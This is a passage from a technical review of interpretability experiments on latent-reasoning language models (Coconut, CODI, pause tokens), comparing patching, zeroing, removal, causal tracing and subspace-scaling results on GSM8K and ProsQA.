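But the direct path may not account for all of the missing 35 points. An average over 50 questions is off-distribution, so some of the loss may come from disrupting the model. Some problems may also need a number from the question at the last step. A problem that ended by subtracting such a number would fail in the blurred run even if the model had used its thoughts for everything else. The team problem does not need one, because 8 and 16 are enough to reach 24.

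Liang and Pan traced this kind of division in their three-layer CODI model. In their simplest task, the model receives three numbers. It multiplies the first two and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third and adds 1 again, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With 3, 5 and 2, the intermediate value is 16 and the answer is 33.

The researchers changed one input number, then restored internal states from the correct run to see which ones corrected the answer. After a change to the second number, restoring the state at the first thought recovered about 80% of answers and restoring it at the second recovered about 70%, while restoring it at later thoughts recovered none. After a change to the third number, restoring the thoughts had no effect, but restoring the state just before the answer recovered every answer. The model had passed the third number directly from the question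 to the answer position. When the researchers blocked that position from attending to the thoughts and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%.

This model needs both the question's numbers and the thoughts to reach the answer, like the AND gate that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. Blurring the numbers would make the thoughts look useless, even though the model fails almost completely without them. So the 20% that Cywinski and colleagues recovered is better read as the share of problems for which the thoughts alone were enough. The model may have relied on them for many more.

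### Storage and computation in alternate steps

In *Scratchpad Thinking*, Sayam Goyal, Peters and colleagues (2025) describe a similar pattern in CODI on GPT-2, where even-numbered latent steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps calculate with them. Interfering with numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps. When they forced the model to answer early, accuracy jumped after the calculation steps. Cywinski and colleagues, who learned of this work late in their own project, consider the two studies' results largely consistent.

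Cywinski and colleagues found the values at the third and fifth vectors, and patching mattered there. This appears to conflict with *Scratchpad Thinking*, where the even steps are the sensitive ones. Different numbering may explain some of the conflict. *Latent reasoning sprint 1*, a forum post on CODI, finds the intermediate values at vectors labelled 2 and 4, which are the third and fifth if the count starts at zero.

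Another possible explanation is that CODI feeds each vector into the next position, so overwriting the vector that holds the 8 also changes what the next position stores. *neverix's shortform* reran part of the analysis on GPT-2 and found that the values were readable at odd-numbered positions, but later calculations attended to the even-numbered positions that followed. Patching a calculation step and editing the next storage step could therefore interfere with the same number.

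The strict alternation does not seem to be general. Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar pattern in CODI on GPT-2, but not in Coconut. In CODI on Llama 3.2 1B, they found that the calculating positions did not clearly alternate with the others. In Liang and Pan's small model, the intermediate value was readable at all six thoughts. An overseer would need to check each model before assuming that the third vector holds the first result.

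### Tasks that need no thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's main finding is that latent reasoning is often unnecessary, which seems to challenge the patching results. They trained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, ended the latent reasoning after zero to five of the six thoughts, and measured how many thoughts each model needed before its answer stopped changing. The table compares this with the effect of replacing every thought with an average one. The gain is measured against a separate model that answers directly.

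| Model | Gain on GSM8K, in points | Loss on GSM8K with average thoughts | Thoughts needed, GSM8K | Thoughts needed, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 16.3 | 26.0 | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 25.4 | 31.5 | 53.6% | 4.0% |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 5.6 | 5.8 | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 25.9 | 25.0 | 37.7% | 0.7% |

On both ProsQA, the path-finding task, and PrOntoQA, the models gave nearly all their final answers without thoughts, and average thoughts changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. Models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their written steps on these tasks. In the three-mode models, thoughts improved accuracy on the logic tasks by at most 0.3 points over direct answers, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the gains in earlier work to training.

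That conclusion bears on Hao and colleagues' proposal that Coconut solves ProsQA by following several paths at once in its thoughts. They had observed that the first thought already strongly favours one candidate. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that this candidate is usually the model's final answer, so the model usually chooses early and has little left to search for in the later thoughts. It might still search in some way while it processes the question.

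Every model in the table lost accuracy on GSM8K without the content of its thoughts, which is consistent with the results of Cywinski and colleagues. For the two Llama models, the loss almost equaled the gain over a direct-answer model. The GPT-2 models lost more than they had gained and fell well below the direct-answer model's 16.8%, so average thoughts may have disrupted them as well as removing information. Cywinski and colleagues can rule out such disruption as an explanation for their own results, because averaging did no harm in their same-value patches.

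Dilgren and Wiegreffe also looked for whole solutions in the latent thoughts on GSM8K. They took the ten top-ranked tokens for each thought and searched them for every step of a known correct solution, though operands could also come from the question. They found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. Solutions from unrelated problems appeared in only 2% to 8% of cases, so chance matches explain little of the result.

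Dilgren and Wiegreffe then dropped the requirement for a known solution. They used the numbers readable in the thoughts to guess which calculation each thought performed, then changed a number in the question to check whether the readable result changed as predicted. For Coconut on GPT-2, every step passed all three such checks in 67% of correct answers. These checks show that the thoughts respond correctly to the question, but not that the answer depends on the thoughts, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that it does. Ouali and colleagues' twin swaps showed that Coconut's thoughts can respond correctly to the question even when the answer does not depend on them.

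Longer problems are harder to trace. For CODI on GPT-2, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found complete solutions in 85% of correctly answered two-step problems but only 20% of five-step problems. In Liang and Pan's model, both intermediate values could be read on three-step problems, but usually only the last one or two could be read on problems with four or more steps. Cywinski and colleagues' templates always have two intermediate values, each at a fixed position. An experimenter who didn't know the position or the expected value in advance could not build the same-value and different-value patches this way.

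## Zeroing one continuous thought at a time

An experimenter can replace a thought with zeros without knowing what it contains, so this can be done at any position and on any question. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zirui Li, Xuefeng Bai and colleagues did this for Coconut and CODI on three base models: GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B. They presented the work in 2026 at an ICLR workshop and at ICML.

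Each model produces six continuous thoughts before it answers. Leaving out the terms for randomness, the causal model is

$$h_t = f_t(h_1, \dots, h_{t-1}, x), \qquad y = g(h_1, \dots, h_6, x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $h_t$ is the thought at step $t$ and $y$ is the answer. The $x$ inside $g$ is the direct path. To intervene at step $t$, the researchers overwrite $h_t$ with zeros, keep the earlier thoughts, and let the model compute the later ones from the altered sequence. They therefore measure the thought's total effect.

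Zeroing a thought removes only the vector the model would have received as input at that position. The position stays in the sequence, so the model still runs its layers there and can use the question and the earlier thoughts, much as it can at a filler dot.

### Flip rates at each step

The first measurement is the flip rate for each step. If $y_i$ is the model's normal answer to question $i$ and $\tilde{y}_i^{(t)}$ is its answer with step $t$ zeroed, then over $N$ questions

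$$\text{Flip}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\tilde{y}_i^{(t)} \neq y_i\big]$$

A flip rate of 15% on the GSM8K test set means about 198 changed answers. Li and colleagues avoided random sampling where they could, so chance should cause few of the flips, unlike in the planted-mistake test of Lanham and colleagues.

In the workshop version of the study, several models reached flip rates of roughly 10–20% or more on GSM8K, while rates on CommonsenseQA mostly stayed below 10%. With the same base model, Coconut generally had higher rates than CODI, especially on GSM8K. Stronger base models had lower rates with both methods.

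The rates also varied by step, and several models were most sensitive in the middle of the sequence. This fits the patching results of Cywinski and colleagues, who found the intermediate values at the third and fifth vectors. Chang and colleagues, however, describe the early vectors as critical. The two studies used different models and edits, so there may be no single position that matters most in general.

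The low rates on CommonsenseQA are plausible because continuous thoughts did not improve accuracy on that dataset in Cywinski and colleagues' model. But part of the gap between the two datasets may come from their answer formats. CommonsenseQA offers only five options, while a GSM8K answer can be any number, so a small disturbance can easily turn one wrong GSM8K answer into another, which the formula counts as a flip.

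The same problem affects the comparison between weaker and stronger models. A weak model gets more questions wrong, often with low confidence, and low-confidence answers are easy to change. Stronger models may change their answers less often because they are more confident, even if they use their thoughts just as much. Reporting right-to-wrong and wrong-to-wrong changes separately would help show whether the difference comes from confidence or from use of the thoughts.

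A low rate at a single step can also result from redundancy. Suppose the third and fourth thoughts in the team problem both encode the 8. Zeroing either one leaves the other in place, so the answer stays at 24, but zeroing both might change it. Li and colleagues edited only one step at a time, so low rates at all six steps would not show that the model could do without its thoughts.

### Why the researchers chose zeros

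In an appendix, Li and colleagues compared six replacements on CODI with the Llama model: zeros, the average of all thoughts, the average thought at the same step, and versions of the original thought and of each average with random noise added. The pattern across steps was similar, but weaker or noisier edits usually changed fewer answers, so the pattern is better supported than the absolute rates.

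They chose zeros because zeroing involves no randomness and no settings to tune, such as the amount of noise. It also works the same way in every model, which they argue makes comparisons fairer, because the strength of the edit does not depend on the typical size of a model's hidden states.

The second reason is only partly convincing. Zeroing always removes the whole vector, but it moves the state by $\lVert h_t - 0 \rVert = \lVert h_t \rVert$, which depends on the state's size. A zero vector may also be further from one model's usual states than from another's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing can push a model off-distribution.

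This matters most when comparing Coconut with CODI. Coconut feeds each thought back unchanged, while CODI first passes it through a small learned network. If the zeros go in before that network, the model receives the network's fixed output for zeros, which may be less disruptive than the zeros themselves. Coconut's higher flip rates could then be partly due to a more disruptive edit.

### When the correct answer becomes decodable

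For the second measurement, the researchers end the latent reasoning after $k$ thoughts and decode an answer. If $\hat{y}_i^{(\le k)}$ is that answer and $y_i^*$ is the correct one, the earliest step from which the correct answer can be decoded is

$$k_i = \min\{k : \hat{y}_i^{(\le k)} = y_i^*\}, \qquad S(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[k_i \le k]$$

and $k_i$ is infinite if the model never gives the correct answer. $S(k)$ is the share of questions for which the correct answer has appeared by step $k$.

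On CommonsenseQA, this share rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off. On GSM8K, it more often kept rising, in several cases up to the sixth step. Stronger base models tended to have more correct answers after the first thought. Li and colleagues found no consistent difference in curve shape between Coconut and CODI models.

$S(k)$ can never fall because a question counts as solved from the first time the correct answer appears, even if the model later abandons it. This can inflate the curves. On a five-option question, a model that guessed afresh at each stop would reach 20% after one step, 36% after two and $1 - 0.8^6 \approx 74\%$ after six. Real answers at successive stops are far more alike than independent guesses, so the inflation is probably much smaller. But some of the rapid early rise on CommonsenseQA could still come from having several chances to choose the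 right option. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's measure, the number of thoughts after which the model's answer stops changing, doesn't have this problem.

A full run can depend on later thoughts even when the answer can be decoded from an earlier one. Suppose that in the team problem the third thought holds the 8 and, in a full run, the fifth holds the 16. If the experimenter stops the model after the third thought, it can triple the 8 in its remaining layers and answer 24, so $k_i = 3$. In the full run, the model instead adds the 16 to the 8, so zeroing the fifth thought might make it answer 8.

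Li and colleagues suggest that in such cases, later steps consolidate a decision the model could already have given. Zeroing the fifth of six thoughts could also produce this pattern by disrupting the model, since the resulting sequence is further from what the model was trained on than one that ends sooner. Patching in same-value and different-value averages at the fifth step, as Cywinski and colleagues did, would help separate the two explanations.

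Li and colleagues also looked for signs that two answers both remain likely as a model reasons. They used yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and kept only those that got both answers when they sampled the model repeatedly. At each thought they took the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, which is 0.5 when the answers are equally likely and close to 0 when one is almost certain.

When they scored the answers "yes" and "no" in the model's usual answer format, this number was low from the start, so one answer already dominated. When they read the thought itself with a probe, the number was much higher and dropped clearly only at the last step. They conclude that the output leans towards one answer well before the internal state has settled. As with any probe, the model may not use the information the probe finds. The main text describes the probe as a fixed prompt that converts a thought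 into probabilities, but the appendix describes classifiers trained on the thoughts.

### Influence from one step to another

The third measurement combines the other two. The researchers zero step $t$, stop the reasoning at a later step $s$, and compare the model's predictions with those from an unedited run stopped at the same place. They use teacher forcing, which means that they supply the correct answer token by token and record the probabilities the model assigns at each token. With $L$ tokens in the answer $a$, the influence of $t$ on $s$ for one question is

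$$W_{t,s} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_{\text{base}}^{(s)}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell}, x)\,\Big\|\,p_{\text{zeroed } t}^{(s)}(\cdot \mid a_{<\ell}, x)\Big)$$

which they average over questions. Suppose 24 is a single token and has a probability of 0.8 when the model stops normally at step 5. Zeroing step 2 lowers this to 0.5, and one other answer has the remaining probability in both cases. The influence of step 2 on step 5 is then $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) \approx 0.19$.

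Li and colleagues drew the results as graphs, keeping only the strongest outgoing link from each step. In models trained to reason in text, influence ran mainly from each step to the next. The latent models had many more links that skipped steps. Coconut often linked early thoughts directly to the last one, while CODI's pattern was less extreme.

They also calculate summary figures from all the links, including weak ones. One is locality, the share of total influence that goes to the next step. Six steps have 15 possible links, five of them between neighbours, so evenly spread influence would give a locality of 0.33. On GSM8K, all three text models had a locality of at least 0.6, and the latent models were markedly lower. The latent models also had longer links on average, and more of their influence went to the last two steps.

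A skipping link does not establish that information bypassed the steps in between, because $W_{t,s}$ measures a change in the answer decoded at step $s$, not in the thought itself. In a model where each thought passes information only to the next and the answer becomes decodable only at step 6, zeroing the first thought would disrupt all the later ones. But it might barely change the answers decoded at steps 2 to 5, because the answer was not decodable there anyway. The strongest link would then run from step 1 to step 6, even though the information had passed through every step.

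The spacing of the thoughts may produce other apparent skips. In Cywinski and colleagues' model, a link from the third vector to the fifth would look like a skip, even though it connects consecutive arithmetic steps.

### A hidden state as a stand-in for a written step

Li and colleagues needed a vector for each written step to compare the formats, so they split the written reasoning into at most six segments and represented each by the last-layer hidden state at its final token. The intervention changes this state but not the words.

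In the latent models, the last-layer state is the thought, which the model feeds back as its next input. An ordinary text model uses that state only to choose the next token. Later tokens attend to lower-layer states at every token of the step. If an experimenter zeroed the last-layer state after "3 + 5 = 8" but kept all the original text, nothing after that point would change. The edit can have an effect only if it alters the next token or re-enters the model in some other way, and Li and colleagues do not specify how it does so.

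In either case, "3 + 5 = 8" remains in the text. The edit might disrupt the start of the second step, but the model could reread the 8, write 8 × 2 = 16 and continue normally. The measured influence would be large at the second step and small at the third, which looks like a chain. A latent model has no written 8 to reread, but it can still use the question and the other thoughts. Some of the contrast between chains and skips may therefore come from the text that the edit leaves intact, rather than from a difference in how the models reason.

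Short written solutions could add to the contrast. The GSM8K training example that Li and colleagues print has only three written steps, and a solution that short leaves the last three places in the graph empty. Three steps have only three possible links, two of them between neighbours, so evenly spread influence would give a locality of 0.67. If the averages count missing links as zero, short solutions alone could raise the text models' locality towards the 0.6 or more that Li and colleagues report. Leaving missing links out would avoid this problem, but the averages for longer links would then come only from problems with longer solutions.

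For a closer comparison, an experimenter could change the first written step to 3 + 5 = 9, let the model continue, and decode an answer after each later step. A model that followed the change would write 18 and then 27, so the first step would influence both the second and the third. Written steps can have distant effects, as the decision to convert to decimal did in Bogdan and colleagues' binary-digits problem.

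## Removing all continuous thoughts, with matched controls

Zeroing one thought at a time leaves five others that may hold the same information. In a June 2026 study, Aswal and colleagues removed all six thoughts at once from Coconut and CODI. They did the same to two control models to check whether any effect came from the vectors a model feeds back to itself or from something else in its training.

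One control is the "pause as thought" version of Coconut from Hao and colleagues, which replaces the fed-back vectors with learned tokens. The other control keeps the fed-back vectors but changes the training curriculum. Ordinary Coconut moves through its training stages in order, but this variant trains on the current stage 70% of the time and on some other stage the rest of the time.

Aswal and colleagues trained first GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and then Llama 3.2 1B, each separately on graph search (ProsQA) and arithmetic (GSM8K). Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so a surprising result in a single model could be an accident of training.

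### Readable patterns in the controls

Aswal and colleagues tested whether Coconut follows several paths at once in its thoughts. They stopped the model after $k$ thoughts, had it continue from the word "Every", and recorded the probability it gave each concept $k$ links from the start. If the model is searching, the probability should be spread over several candidates at first and end up mostly on those that lead to the target.

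Coconut on GPT-2 shows this pattern, with its top-ranked candidate correct on 65.1% of questions after one thought and 92.9% after four. But the pause model rose from 64.9% to 97.3% without feeding any vector back, and the disturbed variant, which does feed vectors back, fell from 90.7% to 70.9%. The pattern therefore follows the curriculum more closely than the recurrence. The figures for four thoughts come from only 182 of the 500 test questions, because the other graphs have fewer than two candidates at that depth.

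The early spread is also only weak evidence that the model holds several paths at once. After one thought, the candidates' combined probability rounded to 0.00 in both Coconut and the pause model. Nearly all the probability was on other outputs, and the apparent spread describes how the tiny remainder was divided among the candidates.

For arithmetic, the researchers used the logit lens to check whether each continuous thought matched an intermediate result from the written solution. They also inserted the same thought positions into the base model and a model trained on written steps, neither of which had learned to use continuous thoughts. The table shows each model's accuracy and its share of matches, averaged over all positions.

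| Model | GPT-2, matches | GPT-2, accuracy | Llama, matches | Llama, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| Written steps | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| Pause tokens | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Disturbed Coconut | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |

On GPT-2, the pause model has the most readable values and the lowest accuracy of the five trained models. On Llama, the base model matches as often as CODI, possibly because some intermediate results also appear as numbers in the question. The disturbed variant on Llama has the fewest matches, yet it is almost as accurate as the model that writes out its steps.

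On GPT-2, CODI's match rate alternates between more than 70% at one position and less than 1% at the next. The model trained only on written steps also alternates, but less sharply, from 51.6% to 7.1% and back to 40.6%. In CODI on Llama, the strict alternation disappears. The division between storage and calculation that *Scratchpad Thinking* describes may therefore come more from the base model, or from training on written solutions, than from CODI's method.

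Aswal and colleagues also checked whether each continuous thought matched the written step with the same number, and found that matches became much rarer at later positions. They take this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. But the test is too strict for CODI. Cywinski and colleagues found that CODI stores one result at every second vector, and a model that does this would fail the test even though its results are in order.

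The controls show that readable values can appear without recurrence. They don't show that CODI doesn't use the values it holds, and the same-value and different-value patches are still good evidence that it does. Determining whether it uses them requires an intervention, so the researchers recommend treating thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

### Accuracy after removal

To remove the thoughts, the researchers skipped all the latent steps, or dropped the pause tokens, so the model went straight to its answer. The table gives accuracy with thoughts, then without them.

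| Model | Graph search, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Graph search, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| Disturbed Coconut | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 44.6% → 23.5% |

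On graph search, Coconut and CODI do as well without their continuous thoughts as with them, which agrees with what Dilgren and Wiegreffe found on the same task. Only the disturbed variant on GPT-2 does worse without them, by about four points.

On arithmetic with GPT-2, Coconut loses 28 points and the pause model only 5. If removal only took away extra positions for computation, the two should have lost similar amounts, so the fed-back vectors seem to matter here. But not all of the 28 points come from lost reasoning, since GPT-2 scored 16.5% when Hao and colleagues trained it to answer directly, about twice what Coconut scores without its thoughts. Coconut's training gives it little practice at answering from an empty latent stretch, so some of its errors probably come from the unfamiliar input.

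The Llama results are harder to explain by recurrence alone. The pause model loses about 23 points on Llama, slightly more than Coconut or CODI, and ends up below the untrained base model. It has no fed-back vectors to lose, so a drop of more than 20 points can come from losing the computation at the extra positions, or just from removing positions the model was trained with.

### When removal improves accuracy

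Removing the continuous thoughts raises the disturbed GPT-2 variant's arithmetic accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%. If the fall in accuracy measured how much the model's answers depend on its thoughts, that dependence would be negative here, which makes no sense.

Accuracy shows only the net effect of removing the thoughts. In the disturbed variant, removal turned 74 right answers wrong and 184 wrong answers right, so at least 258 of the 1,319 answers (about 20%) changed, not counting changes from one wrong answer to another. In the pause model, at least 9% changed. By this measure, the disturbed variant depends more on its thoughts, even though they mislead it more often than they help.

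Removing the thoughts may also have switched the model to written reasoning. The disturbed variant kept returning to other stages throughout training, and the earlier stages include written steps, so without thoughts it may write the solution out. Its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written steps, and on Llama the corresponding figures are 49.4% and 53.3%. If the model did switch, the experiment compared latent reasoning with written reasoning, and even the flip rate would not show what the model does with no reasoning at all. Checking the model's output for written steps after removal would show whether it switched.

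### Restoring thoughts during another question

Causal tracing avoids this problem because it keeps the thoughts in place and changes what they contain. It uses three runs, starting with a clean run in which the model might answer the team problem with 24. In the corrupted run, the model receives a partner question with a different answer, such as 7. In the patched run, it receives the partner question again, but the experimenter replaces some of its internal states with states copied from the clean run. If the copied states carry the answer, the output should move back towards 24.

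Aswal and colleagues compare the models' predictions with those of the clean run over the tokens of the answer. With $\overline{D}$ as the average KL divergence from the clean predictions,

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 1 means the patch completely restored the clean predictions, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it pushed the predictions further from the clean ones.

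For Coconut on GPT-2, the partner question gave an average divergence of 10.157 on arithmetic. Restoring all the thoughts reduced this to 3.165, a recovery of $1 - 3.165/10.157 \approx 0.69$. Restoring the whole question instead gave a recovery of 0.52. The original thoughts therefore moved the model strongly towards the original answer even when it was given a different question.

In the same model, restoring any one of the first three thoughts gave a recovery of about 0.4, while restoring only the last gave 0.07. The difference is probably because an early thought feeds into all the later ones. Aswal and colleagues describe the thoughts as the strongest site in CODI as well, but the divergences they list give 0.48 for its thoughts and 0.60 for the question.

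The disturbed variant's thoughts had a recovery of 0.64, close to ordinary Coconut's. Tracing shows that these thoughts influence the answer when they are present, although the model's better performance without them might, on its own, have suggested that they were useless.

On graph search with GPT-2, restoring Coconut's thoughts recovered only 0.07, compared with 0.90 for restoring the question. The researchers treat the thoughts' effect on this task as zero, though they found small effects when they restored the output of the attention or feed-forward layers separately instead of the full internal state.

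Removal and tracing also disagree in the opposite direction. Coconut on Llama lost 21 points on arithmetic when its thoughts were removed, but restoring them recovered only about 0.2, which the researchers call negligible. Both results make sense if the model needs something in those positions but uses little of the information they hold about the question. This fits the claim by Zhang and colleagues that the thoughts act as placeholders, at least for this model.

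Recovery could also be low because the model needs both its thoughts and the original question's numbers, as in an AND gate. In that case, restoring the thoughts alone won't produce the right answer.

### Scaling the part that affects the loss

The researchers also asked whether a thought's influence comes from a small part of the vector. They calculated the gradient of the loss at each thought, which gives the direction in which a small change would most affect the model's prediction of the correct answer. They then kept the few directions that accounted for 95% of the gradients' combined squared size across many questions.

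If the columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, $BB^\top h$ is the loss-sensitive part of a thought $h$. The intervention multiplies this part by $\alpha$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)BB^\top h$$

For example, suppose a thought has two coordinates, (3, 4), and only the first is loss-sensitive. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives (0, 4), and $\alpha = 5$ gives (15, 4). As a control, the researchers scaled a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. For Coconut on GPT-2, whose thoughts have 768 dimensions, the loss-sensitive part had about 127 dimensions on arithmetic and 12 on graph search.

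The table shows arithmetic accuracy after setting each part to zero.

| Model | GPT-2, loss-sensitive part | GPT-2, random part | Llama, loss-sensitive part | Llama, random part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 23.6% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 26.9% |
| Coconut | 9.2% | 34.6% | 31.3% | 33.4% |
| Disturbed Coconut | 9.9% | 28.9% | 50.9% | 51.7% |
| CODI | 35.7% | 41.6% | 11.3% | 44.6% |

On GPT-2, zeroing the sensitive part of the disturbed variant's thoughts cuts its accuracy from 30.8% to 9.9%, but removing all the thoughts raises it to 39.1%. The model evidently uses its thoughts when it has them, even damaged ones, and answers some other way when it has none. The random control lost only two points, so the large drop depends on which part of the vector is zeroed.

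CODI on Llama shows a milder version of this effect. Its accuracy is 23.5% without thoughts and 11.3% with the sensitive part zeroed. Coconut on Llama loses only about two points from 33.2%, which again suggests that it makes little use of what its thoughts contain.

These directions come from the loss on the correct answer. The researchers got nearly the same results when they repeated the analysis with the model's predicted answer, which suggests that the directions reflect the model's behaviour rather than the experimenter's knowledge.

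On graph search, zeroing the sensitive part changed almost nothing, so they amplified it instead. At $\alpha = 100$, this changed 34.4% of the answers from Coconut on GPT-2, compared with 1.2% for the random subspace. The sensitive part makes up about 2.6% of the thought's length, so multiplying it by 100 adds a vector more than two and a half times as long as the original thought. A random 12-dimensional subspace would hold about an eighth of the length on average, so the control edit was even larger. Since it had much less effect, the direction of the edit clearly matters. But at $\alpha = 10$ only 0.2% of answers changed, and a disturbance as large as the one at $\alpha = 100$ would never occur in normal use.

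Coconut on Llama was much more sensitive. At $\alpha = 5$, the edit changed half of its graph-search answers, while the random control changed none. The sensitive part made up about 2% of the thought's length, so the edit moved the thought by less than a tenth of its length. Removal had no effect on this model's accuracy, so it would not have revealed this sensitivity. With CODI on Llama, no answers changed even at $\alpha = 100$.

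The pause model provides the comparison missing from Chang and colleagues' steering experiments. On GPT-2, amplifying the sensitive part of the pause model's states changed 49.4% of graph-search answers at $\alpha = 100$, more than in Coconut. So continuous thoughts are not the only states with a direction that can change the answer. On Llama, the pause model's answers hardly changed until $\alpha$ reached 100, where the random control changed even more of them, so recurrence may make a difference on Llama.

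Amplification is less informative for arithmetic. For CODI on GPT-2 at $\alpha = 100$, the random edit changed 94.4% of answers and the loss-sensitive edit changed 40.0%, so the flip rate at that strength mostly measures damage. The method also failed for the disturbed variant's graph search on GPT-2, where random directions changed 39.7% of answers at $\alpha = 5$ and the supposedly sensitive ones changed 2.0%.

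### Redundancy and the Hydra effect

If the answer stays the same after the continuous thoughts are removed, another route in the model may have taken over. Aswal and colleagues base this argument on *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which described self-repair in language models.

They illustrate the problem with a toy model. An input $u$ sets an internal value $x$, which normally equals $u$. The output is $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $f$ is a later component that can respond to $x$. Two choices of $f$ give an output that doesn't change when an experimenter sets $x$ to zero:

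$$f_{\text{repair}}(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad f_{\text{erasure}}(x,u) = -x$$

Suppose $u$ is 24. In the repair circuit, $x$ normally supplies the whole output and $f$ adds nothing. When the experimenter sets $x$ to zero, $f$ supplies the 24 instead. In the erasure circuit, $f$ always cancels $x$, so the output is zero with or without the intervention. Zeroing $x$ doesn't change the output of either circuit, even though $x$ normally produces the answer in the first and contributes nothing in the second. McGrath and colleagues report that these simple circuits describe real language models surprisingly well.

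Setting $x$ to 27 instead can distinguish the two circuits, because the repair circuit then gives $27 + 24 = 51$ while the erasure circuit still gives zero. A wrong value can expose an influence that removal hides, much as damaging the disturbed variant's thoughts did. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continue the research on how models compensate for changes to their own components.

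Besides using a hidden backup, a model without its continuous thoughts could reach the answer in two other ways. It could use the direct path from the question, which may be active in every run, in which case the thoughts are redundant all along. Or it could write out steps that it produces only when it has no thoughts, in which case the intervention changes the model's method.

Causal tracing makes redundancy a less convincing explanation for graph search. The partner question doesn't support the original answer, so the model can't get that answer directly from the question. If Coconut's thoughts also carried the answer, restoring them should have recovered at least some of it, but on GPT-2 they recovered just 0.07. The test is imperfect because the partner question concerns different concepts, and the original answer may make no sense as a reply to it. Still, the result fits a model that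 takes its answer from the question better than one that can get it equally well from the question or the thoughts.

### Graded use or bypassed thoughts

Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use their thoughts to varying degrees, and criticise earlier work for asking only whether a model uses or bypasses them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe instead emphasise that latent tokens are often unnecessary for the answer, especially in logic. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) uses chess to test whether thoughts serve as a working scratchpad, and its subtitle describes it as a "causal case for weights over the scratchpad".

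These positions conflict less than they seem, because thoughts can influence an answer without being necessary for it. On graph search, there is almost no evidence that the thoughts are necessary. The evidence that they influence the answer consists of small effects in separate layers and answer flips under amplification, which required extreme edits in GPT-2. The term "graded use" is accurate, but it makes this influence sound more substantial than the evidence suggests.

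The graded view also needs a baseline, such as the pause model, because almost any input a network attends to will have some effect on its output. On GPT-2 arithmetic, restoring the states at the pause model's pause positions gave a recovery of 0.43, compared with 0.69 for Coconut's thoughts. Much of Coconut's recovery might therefore come from computation that any extra position allows, and only the difference suggests that the fed-back vectors add something.

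Aswal and colleagues also tested how much the thoughts change from step to step by using a copy of each thought to predict the next. A score of 1 means the prediction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than guessing the average thought. For Coconut on GPT-2, copying scored 0.99 on graph search, where the thoughts weren't needed and stayed nearly the same, and −0.66 on arithmetic, where they were needed and changed substantially.

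That link does not hold for Llama, where Coconut's thoughts on arithmetic were also nearly static, with a score of 0.97, but removing them caused a 21-point drop. Six nearly identical vectors are unlikely to hold successive steps of a calculation. Their similarity, the weak recovery, and the two-point loss from zeroing the sensitive part suggest that the model depends mainly on having its latent positions filled.

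The evidence for the graded view is strongest for the disturbed variant on GPT-2, where zeroing the sensitive part of the thoughts reduced accuracy by two thirds. If the model simply bypassed its thoughts, damaging them would do no harm. However, this result comes from one small model, and the same edit on Llama reduced accuracy by less than a point.

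## How reliance on latent states changes during training

The disturbed variant of Coconut showed that how a model uses its latent states can depend on training details that a test of the finished model doesn't reveal. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) ran intervention tests on checkpoints saved throughout training. They used Coconut and CODI to train GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, mainly on ProsQA, the path-finding task.

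### Editing the question

Their main test changes the question without editing the reasoning. One ProsQA question asks whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. Eva is a zumpus, every zumpus is a jompus, every jompus is a terpus and every terpus is a gerpus, so the answer is gerpus. Changing the last link to "every terpus is a boompus" makes boompus the correct answer, and a model that traces the links should switch to it.

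Jin and colleagues generated these edits automatically. They first tried redirecting the last link of the correct path to the other candidate. If the old answer was still reachable, they looked for a different link that every route to it used. They then used a search program to confirm that the old answer had become unreachable and the new one reachable. This produced 405 pairs from the 500 test questions. The other 95 had too many alternative routes for a single edit to switch the answer.

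If $A$ is the correct answer to the original question $x$ and $B$ is the correct answer to the edited question $x'$, the score is

$$\text{CFR} = \Pr\big[\hat{y}(x') = B \mid \hat{y}(x) = A\big]$$

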